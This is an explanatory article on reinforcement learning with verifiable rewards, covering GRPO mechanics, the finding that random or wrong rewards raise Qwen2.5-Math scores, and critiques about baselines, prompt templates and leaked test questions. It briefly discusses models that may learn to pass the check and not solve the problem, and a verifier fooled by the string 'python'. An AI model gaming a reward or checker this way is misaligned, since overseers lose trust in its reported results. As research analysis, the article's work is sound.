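# What reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches language models

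## How training with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. When Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the marking with a coin toss in *Spurious Rewards*, a mathematics model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 points with correct marking. Understanding why a coin toss has any effect requires looking at how the training updates the model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

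### From predicting text to earning rewards

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write a response, it draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes compound. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the full response becomes about 145 times more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a "policy". *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, with the reward arriving only when the response is complete.

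Because the model samples, the same prompt yields different responses on different tries. How different they are depends on the policy entropy, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define over all possible responses $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ gives to the response $y$. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so experimenters often report the average entropy at each token position instead. If a model gives four tokens a probability of 25% each, the entropy at that position is 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 and the output is nearly deterministic.

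A model goes through earlier stages of training before RLVR, and much of the later argument depends on what it learned in them. The first and most expensive is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. Developers often add a mid-training stage, which continues this prediction on a narrower and more carefully chosen body of text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports an experiment of this kind. A model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 3.2% of the competition problems in the MATH collection after training on 400 billion tokens of general text, and 14.4% after a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics.

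Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same prediction objective but applies it to selected pairs of prompts and good responses, so that the model answers requests it might otherwise have treated as text to continue. In RLVR, the model writes its own examples, and training makes each one more or less likely, depending on its reward. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a second model that predicts which responses people would prefer. RLVR uses a program instead, so it only works in areas such as mathematics and coding where a program can check the response. Some developers run RLVR straight after pre-training, while others fine-tune first. "Base model" here means whichever model RLVR starts from.

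### One step of GRPO

The coin-toss result and much of the research on RLVR rely on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well a response should do. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each response with others to the same prompt.

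A step begins with a prompt. One problem that Shao and colleagues print will serve: find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The current model writes a group of $G$ responses, called rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; eight are enough for an example. A program called the verifier then extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with the reference answer, $3\sqrt{13}$, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores everything before the answer. (The original GRPO runs scored responses with a trained reward model. RLVR keeps the algorithm and puts a verifier in that place.)

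Next comes the advantage, which measures how far a rollout's reward $r_i$ lies above or below the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of the eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, which is +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, which is −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

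A correct rollout counts for more when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. A single correct rollout among eight would get +2.65, while seven correct ones would get only +0.38 each. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every rollout sits exactly at the average and the group gives the update no direction. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO that discards such groups. Low entropy makes these groups more common, since a model that writes nearly the same response eight times will usually get all eight right or all eight wrong.

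The update then adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, to increase an objective $J(\theta)$. Each token contributes a term $L_{i,t}$, the average of these terms over a rollout is $S_i$, and the objective averages $S_i$ over the group:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right], \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}$$

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

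$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and sampled groups. Rollout $i$ is $y_i$, its length in tokens is $|y_i|$, its token at position $t$ is $y_{i,t}$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the model being updated, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. A ratio of 1.1 means the token has become 10% more likely since sampling. The function "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed reference copy. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the size of the drift, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

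Taking the smaller of the two products clips the objective in only one direction for each token. The objective stops growing once the ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ for a token in a correct rollout, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ for a token in a wrong one. Past those points, the token contributes nothing to the gradient. If the ratio has moved in the unwanted direction, as when a token from a correct rollout has become less likely, the token still contributes to the gradient, and the update can reverse the change.

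With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token that began at a probability of 0.50 can earn credit for increases up to 0.60, while one that began at 0.010 can earn it only up to 0.012. Updates driven by other tokens can still push a probability past this limit. Shao and colleagues attribute the coin-toss gains to a bias that the clipping rule introduces. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, when the two models are identical and every ratio equals 1. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of rollouts, so its clipping rule could never have taken effect. Clipping does take effect in runs that reuse a batch for several updates.

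Implementations of the algorithm vary. *DeepSeekMath* sets the drift penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.04, whereas *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty to encourage exploration. DAPO allows different upper and lower clipping limits. It also averages over all the tokens in a group, while the original algorithm divides by each rollout's length and so gives a token in a long rollout less weight than one in a short rollout. Two papers that both report "RLVR" may therefore differ in the parts of the algorithm that an explanation of random rewards depends on.

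### The same push for every token

The advantage $A_i$ has no index $t$, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If one of the two correct rollouts misreads a coordinate, corrects the mistake ten lines later and ends with $3\sqrt{13}$, the misreading gets +1.73 along with the correction. Every token in a derivation that is sound until a slip in its last line gets −0.58.

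Averaging over many groups partly corrects this. If a phrase appears equally often in right and wrong rollouts, the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel. A habit that is more common in right rollouts becomes more frequent, whether or not it helped produce the right answers. By the same reasoning, if a fair coin toss decides the rewards, the updates should cancel for every habit, because none is more common in the rewarded rollouts. A gain of 21 points from such rewards therefore needs an explanation.

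*DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. This ties credit more closely to the steps that deserve it, but it requires judging intermediate steps, which a program that only compares final answers cannot do.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual score for a trained model is pass@1, the average share of problems that a single response solves. A second measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of $k$ responses solves, and it can be much higher than pass@1. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's early programming model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one response per problem and 70.2% with 100.

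Drawing exactly $k$ responses per problem and counting the successes gives a noisy estimate. The Codex researchers instead drew a larger number $n$ (200 in their case), counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. With ten responses, two of them correct, and $k = 5$, the fraction is 56/252, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252 \approx 0.78$. Calculating the estimate directly from the observed success rate, 0.2 here, is biased and gives a result that is too low on average. In this example, it gives $1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$.

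When the true chance of success per attempt is known, though, the simple formula is exact. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of only 1% on that problem, but it will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large $k$ to gauge coverage, meaning how much probability a model gives to correct solutions, including those it rarely produces. The same arithmetic applies to training. At 1% per attempt, a group of eight rollouts contains a correct one only about 8% of the time, and the other groups have no correct rollout for the reward to reinforce.

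Models with the same average score can also differ in which problems they solve. One model might solve half of a test's problems on every attempt and the other half never, while another might solve every problem on half of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at $k=256$ the first still scores 50% and the second scores close to 100%. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the choice of tokens is. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a comparison at a single temperature can favour small or large values of $k$.

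### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of competition problems. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 of the 12,500 problems in MATH. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes MATH-500 as covering seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. The AMC tests use problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students. The version in Hugging Face's *AIMO Validation AMC* has 83 problems from the 2022 and 2023 papers, with the multiple-choice questions reworded to have integer answers. The AIME is the harder invitational exam that follows the AMC. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets 15 questions per AIME paper, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

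A change in score is more reliable on a larger test. Each MATH-500 problem counts for 0.2 points, so the gain from coin-toss rewards amounts to 107 more problems solved, from a starting score of 49.4%. The sampling error at that level is a little over 2 points, so luck in the choice of problems does not explain a gain of 21 points. A year's two AIME papers have 30 questions in total, each counting for 3.3 points, so a rise of 5 points can easily be noise. The answer format also matters. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the correct one.

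MATH-500 no longer separates the strongest systems. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4%. MATH-500 is still useful for testing small open models that researchers can afford to retrain with a different reward.

### Three questions about a higher score

Papers on RLVR often conflate three questions that need different evidence. One is whether a gain in score is real. A base model may score poorly because the prompt does not suit it or because it puts its answer where the verifier does not check, and training that fixes only these problems will still raise the score substantially. Establishing that a gain is real requires a fair baseline and test problems that were not in the model's training data.

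A rise in pass@1, even a well-measured one, doesn't show that a model has gained a new ability. Raising the chance of solving a problem from 10% to 90% makes a model much more useful, but the base model could already solve that problem. This shift of probability towards responses the base model could already produce is called sharpening. Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any genuine improvement in capability. To argue for a new ability, researchers have to compare coverage before and after training, or look at problems the base model had almost no chance of solving.

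Neither pass@1 nor pass@k shows which behaviour or goal the reward reinforced. The verifier returns the same 1 for $3\sqrt{13}$ whether the model worked out the distance or recalled the problem from its training text, and the update strengthens whichever it did. A rising reward is also consistent with either the goal of producing correct mathematics or the goal of passing the check. These goals lead to different behaviour only on problems where the check accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one, and ordinary benchmarks are built to contain as few of those as possible.

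## Experiments that replaced the correct reward with a random or wrong one

If training with verifiable rewards works because the reward identifies correct answers, a reward that doesn't identify them should help very little. Shao and colleagues tested this by training one model repeatedly with the same algorithm and settings, but with different rules for scoring each response 1 or 0. They posted the paper in June 2025, revised it in February 2026, and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML that year.

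The runs were small, each taking about a day on eight A100 GPUs. At each step, the model generated 16 responses to each of 64 problems from DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems with reference answers. GRPO then made eight updates from those 1,024 responses, so clipping could take effect. The researchers left out the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, partly because it would have complicated the comparison. The main results were measured after 300 steps.

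### The five rewards

The standard reward checks the response against the reference answer. For the majority-vote reward, the researchers sampled 64 responses per problem from the base model before training and used the most common final answer as the label, whether or not it was right. The format reward gives a 1 to any response that contains a non-empty `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a frame around an answer, even if the answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-Math's standard prompt already includes an instruction to use `\boxed{}`, so this reward only encourages the model to follow its instructions.

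The random reward gives each response a 1 with a fixed probability $\gamma$, which was 0.5 in the main runs. With $\gamma$ at 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points, although the speed varied. At 0.001, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing a 1, so on average about one of the 64 groups in a step contributes to the update. In that group, one arbitrary response gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. With $\gamma$ at 0, every advantage is zero, and the model did not change.

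For the incorrect reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong. They gave a 1 to responses that matched that wrong answer and a 0 to all others, including correct ones. By contrast, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a study of leaked test questions, included a fully inverted reward, which gives a 1 to every wrong answer. Shao and colleagues' rule is the majority-vote rule applied to the problems where the vote was wrong, so it still reinforces the answer that the base model was already most likely to give. Because of this filtering, the incorrect-reward runs used a different, and probably harder, set of problems from the other runs.

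### Gains on MATH-500 and the AIME

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. It gained 29.1 points with correct rewards, 27.1 with majority vote, 24.1 with incorrect labels, 21.4 with random rewards and 13.8 with the format reward. Training on a single correctly labelled problem added 26.0 points. The 2-point gap between correct rewards and majority vote is within the sampling error of a 500-question test, but the 7.7-point gap between correct and random rewards is probably too large to come from the choice of questions. Gains appeared within the first 50 steps, though random rewards took longer to reach their full effect. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, random rewards did little until after step 100.

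The ranking of the rewards is less certain than the finding that all of them helped. The run with the format reward reached 71.4% after 150 steps but ended at 63.2%. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, gave earlier figures in May 2025 in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. There, the format reward (+19.8) did better than the random one (+15.8), and correct rewards did best (+24.6). Shao and colleagues report a similar pattern on the AMC problems, but the text of their first version gives the same gains for AMC as for MATH-500, which looks like a copying error.

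The rewards differ more clearly on AIME. On the 2024 questions, correct rewards added 15.3 points, while the format, incorrect and random rewards each added a little over 10. On the 2025 questions, which came out after every model in the study was released, correct rewards clearly led, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The largest of these gains is equivalent to between one and two questions. Shao and colleagues suggest that the 2025 questions are less similar to what the model learned in pre-training, which leaves less for a spurious reward to bring out. Another possible explanation is that the model's training data contained the 2024 questions.

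Spurious rewards work much like a placebo group in a drug trial. Because random rewards can raise the score so much, a large gain from correct rewards doesn't prove that the reward taught the model to get answers right. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend in their summary for ICML that future studies include spurious rewards as a control.

Correct and random rewards may raise the score in different ways. If so, the 7.7-point difference between their gains is a poor measure of how much information about correctness contributed. The experiment also does not show what much longer training would do. Lambert argued in Interconnects that academic runs use far less computing power than those at the leading laboratories, and he expected that training at a larger scale would eventually teach models new behaviours.

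### The same rewards on other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four came from Meta's Llama 3 family, and two were versions of OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

On OLMo2-7B, which began at 9.0% on MATH-500, only correct rewards brought a significant gain. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct began at 36.8% and improved with correct and majority-vote rewards, but format, incorrect and random rewards gave no comparable benefit. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every reward except the random one, even from incorrect labels. Only Qwen2.5-Math, a version with extra training in mathematics, showed the large and consistent gains from random rewards for which the paper is best known.

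Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate in a mostly correct reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on some training questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Training stopped working for Qwen at 50%, where the right and wrong signals balance out, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

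Comparing rewards also tells researchers little when a model has little room to improve. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, two Qwen2.5 "Instruct" models, which had already been through reinforcement learning, barely improved under any reward, including the correct one. A researcher who tested only those models might conclude that random and correct rewards are equally useless.

Shao and colleagues attribute the differences between model families to what each model learned in pre-training. Their comparison cannot isolate that cause, because Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in many other ways and each model trained on its own responses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later reduced this problem by training two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, saved at different points in its earlier training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. The outcomes still differed, so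 they must depend on the model being trained as well as on which responses happened to be rewarded.

### Writing code without running it

One habit that Qwen2.5-Math may have learned in pre-training is what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. The model includes a short Python program in its solution and then writes the program's output itself, without running the code. On the distance problem from the previous section, it wrote a program that applies the distance formula and gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then simplified $\sqrt{117}$ to $3\sqrt{13}$ without using code.

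The output that the model imagines for its code isn't always right. When the researchers asked for 999 in base six, the model wrote code with a suitable method but gave the output as 4323 instead of 4343. It got 1000 right with similar code. When they reworded the problem as counting objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model solved the 999 case in words, without code. Whether the model writes code seems to depend on how a question is phrased, and the researchers conjecture that it saw many solutions with code in pre-training.

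Before any reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH-500 contained code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than responses in words alone. The first version of the paper gives two figures for the accuracy without code, 28.0% in the introduction and 35.0% in a table. Only the lower one matches the model's overall score:

$$0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 \approx 49.4$$

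The higher figure would give 51.8. The same sum reproduces the overall scores of the other three models for which Shao and colleagues report both accuracies.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change in score when forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
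| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |

Answers that contained code were more often right in the two mathematics models and more often wrong in the other two models that wrote code. The Llama models, OLMo2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote none. A process that only strengthens a model's existing habits would therefore help Qwen2.5-Math and harm OLMo2-7B-SFT, while Llama would have no coding habit to strengthen. Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards cause such a process through the clipping rule.

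During training, code use in Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose to about 90% within 15 steps under most of the rewards. Under random rewards it rose more slowly and peaked at 95.6%. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If 95% of responses contain code and the two accuracies stay as they were, the score becomes

$$0.95 \times 60.9 + 0.05 \times 28.0 \approx 59.3$$

This is a rise of 9.9 points, or a little under half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards.

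Shao and colleagues' own breakdown shows that the assumption of fixed accuracies is too simple. They sorted the MATH-500 problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps with random rewards. Over those steps, the number of solved problems rose from 247 to 325. About 64 of the 78 extra problems came from the group where the model switched from words to code, and accuracy in that group rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. That fits the code explanation. However, accuracy also rose by 12.3 points on the problems where the model switched from code to words, although it should have fallen if the accuracies were fixed. On the problems where the model used code both times, accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Code accounts for a large part of the gain, but something else about the responses also changed.

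With correct rewards, code use rose at first and then fell. After 150 steps, 47% of responses contained code, compared with 82% under random rewards and 93% under the format reward. If accuracy with code and accuracy in words had each stayed the same, this shift towards words would have lowered the score to about 44%, but it reached 78.2%. On the 103 problems that the model answered in words both before and after training, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 88.3%. This is the paper's best evidence that the correct reward did more than encourage code, and the overall score alone would not have shown it.

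### Encouraging and discouraging code

The link between code and accuracy could still be non-causal. Qwen2.5-Math may use code on problems that are easy for it, or training may increase both code use and accuracy for a common reason. To test this, Shao and colleagues changed the amount of code directly.

They first forced every response, without any training, to open with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is 70% of the gain from training with random rewards. The result supports a causal role for code, but the sentence may also have helped in other ways. Responses with code were 60.9% accurate, so switching every response to code would have produced a smaller rise. This model is also unusually sensitive to changes in its prompt. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct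 by 28.6.

Next they trained the models with a reward of 1 for any response containing the string "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained code. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while other models improved little. The reward doesn't depend on whether the program makes sense, but it works because Qwen2.5-Math usually writes a relevant program after writing "python".

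Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which a verifier wrongly accepted responses that contained "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. Rewarding the same string can raise a benchmark score or sharply lower it, depending on what the model tends to write along with it.

Finally, Shao and colleagues discouraged code by changing several of the original rewards so that a response got a 1 only if it met the original rule and did not contain "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if it had worked by encouraging code. Correct rewards still produced gains, so their benefit does not depend on code. Incorrect labels helped as much as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less on the AMC and AIME, so most of their effect must come from something other than code.

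These runs did not include the random reward, whose gain most needs explaining. If they had, the no-code condition would have made that reward no longer purely random, because responses with code could never earn a 1.

The no-code condition had the opposite effect on OLMo2-7B-SFT, which writes code almost all the time and does it badly. The format and incorrect rewards made this model worse on their own, but raised its score by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when the condition was added. A reward that ignores correctness can therefore help a model outside the Qwen family if it steers the model away from a method it uses badly. Qwen2.5-7B, whose code is also poor, improved in the same way. Averaged over the rewards that changed its style, 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it switched from code to words.

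Habits other than writing code also matter. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, and their responses with code often avoid this. Shao and colleagues tried a reward that gave a 0 to any response in which some string appeared more than ten times, and a 1 to everything else. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and the AMC, while the other models changed little or got worse. Code may therefore appear to help partly because responses with code are more likely to reach an answer.

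### Why wrong labels helped

Shao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the 24.1-point gain from incorrect labels. The first is that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so a response that reaches them contains mostly sound reasoning, which the update reinforces. The second is that the reward works partly like the format reward, because a response can match a label only if it finishes and presents an answer that the verifier can extract. In their slides, they also suggest that a few of the "incorrect" labels may have been correct answers in a form that the answer checker failed to recognise.

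Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong labels by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases the checker had marked equal expressions as different. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the labels against the lists with a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge, and removed every label that matched. This cut the data by 16.4%, to 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 examples by hand and found no errors by the judge.

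When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on the AIME than the same model trained on correct labels. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of only 5 points on MATH-500. The wrong labels also did no better than a format reward. This favours the hypothesis that wrong labels work mainly by encouraging complete, readable answers, and suggests that near-miss reasoning explains little of their effect. Some of the labels in the uncleaned set were correct, which may also explain why those labels kept their effect without code. However, Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times higher than Shao and colleagues did, so the cleaner labels may not explain all of the wider gap.

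Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, which is too strong a claim for the coin-toss results. They tested random labels by making the "correct" answer to each problem an arbitrary whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. But that reward still depends on what the model writes, since only the rare response that happens to give the arbitrary number avoids a 0. A coin toss uses no labels and favours no answer over any other, so mislabelled data cannot explain its effect.

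## Checks on baselines and leaked test questions

The MATH-500 gains in the previous section all start from 49.4%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before reinforcement learning. Other groups tested the same model, also before reinforcement learning, on the same questions and got scores between about 51% and 72%. If the higher scores are fairer, most of the gain from random rewards disappears. Another criticism is that the model may have seen the questions in pre-training.

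### Different scores for the same untrained model

In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards* and three that rewarded a model for its own confidence. They compared the score each paper reported before training with the figure in Qwen's official release or in a standardised evaluation. For *Spurious Rewards*, the standardised figure was 64.3%, which is 14.9 points higher than the paper's starting score. That difference is about 70% of the gain from random rewards. In several of the seven papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under proper testing.

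Chandak and colleagues blame ordinary test settings: the prompt format, the sampling temperature, the limit on response length and the way the program extracts an answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of answer formats, describes a small extraction rule in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code. If the reference answer is a letter from A to E and the extracted answer is not, the code looks for a letter elsewhere in the response. A stricter program would mark some of the same responses wrong.

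In the online discussion of the post, a reader objected that the comparison mixed two harnesses (a harness is the software that prompts a model, collects its responses and marks them). A better harness might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and leave the gain from training intact. Checking this would require running both models in the same harness. The post's writers replied that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They added that two other papers had also measured the untrained model at about 64%. Their main point was that if better test settings can raise accuracy, a higher score after training is weak evidence of better reasoning, and they said this did not depend on the exact figure. The reader accepted that point but thought the post showed that the papers had too little evidence, not that their findings were false.

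That reading seems right, although a uniform boost of 15 points is unlikely because it would raise the random-reward model's score from 70.8% to about 86%, above the 82.9% that Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored in the standardised evaluation. A smaller boost is quite possible.

### What a change of prompt can do

Much of the disagreement about the starting score probably comes from the chat template, the standard markup that separates the user's text from the assistant's. The base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained on conversations in this format. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, posted in July 2025 and later published at AAAI, Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues tested it with and without the official template, always taking the most likely next token. It scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. The score of the instruction-tuned version, which had been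 trained on the template, changed by only 1.4 points.

A meaningless prompt can raise a model's score without any training. In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao and colleagues put the test questions into pseudo-Latin placeholder text from LaTeX's `\lipsum` command. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher than with the default prompt, and higher than with any serious prompt they tried, including one from the standardised evaluation.

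A more sensible prompt did better still. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that showing the model one worked example raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%. RLVR on the same example raised it to 79.2%, so the prompt alone produced 87% of the gain from training. Averaged over six tests, the prompt raised the score from 22.4% to 37.4%, and training raised it to 40.2%. The starting score may be low partly because the model repeats itself. The same paper found repetition in about 20% of the model's MATH-500 responses, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model.

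The table below compares each final score from Shao and colleagues' runs with three starting scores: their own, the standardised one, and the one without a template.

| Reward | Final score | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
| Incorrect labels | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | +1.3 |
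| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

The last two columns have the weakness the reader pointed out, because they mix harnesses. They probably understate the gains, since a better prompt might also have helped the trained models. Still, the model trained with random rewards scored about the same as the untrained model does without the template. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain is adaptation to the template. On that view, training with random rewards mainly restored performance that an unsuitable prompt had suppressed. But the Spurious Rewards team had reported a month earlier that their results held under several prompts, which suggests that one bad template is not the whole explanation.

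### Noise from seeds and settings

The standardised figure of 64.3% comes from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. (Prabhu co-wrote both that paper and the post.) The researchers first measured how much a score varies when the model stays the same.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws during sampling. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, and they varied most on AIME 2024 and a 40-question version of the AMC test. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and one small model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between clusters with different hardware. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests as small as the AIME. Averaging removes most of the luck in sampling, but not the luck in which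 30 questions are on the test.

Scores on MATH-500 are much steadier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three seeds, so the dispute over its starting score comes from prompts and settings, not noise.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three publicly released models that other groups had trained from it in the same evaluation harness, with settings tuned for each model. All three had been trained on correct rewards, so the comparison does not cover training with other kinds of reward.

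| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, untrained | 64.3% | 17.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 30.1% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 34.9% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 34.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |

Correct rewards still raise MATH-500 scores by 12 to 15 points over a fair baseline. On AIME 2025, the changes range from −0.9 to +2.0 points, well within the variation between seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the difference between results on the two AIME exams to overfitting. Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math was trained on the older questions before reinforcement learning began.

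### Completing test questions from memory

Wu and colleagues tested that possibility by cutting off each test question partway through and asking the model to continue. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which is about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B produced a different question about divisors. The opening words give no hint of $2^{24}$, so Qwen's training data must have included the question or a close copy.

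The next table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

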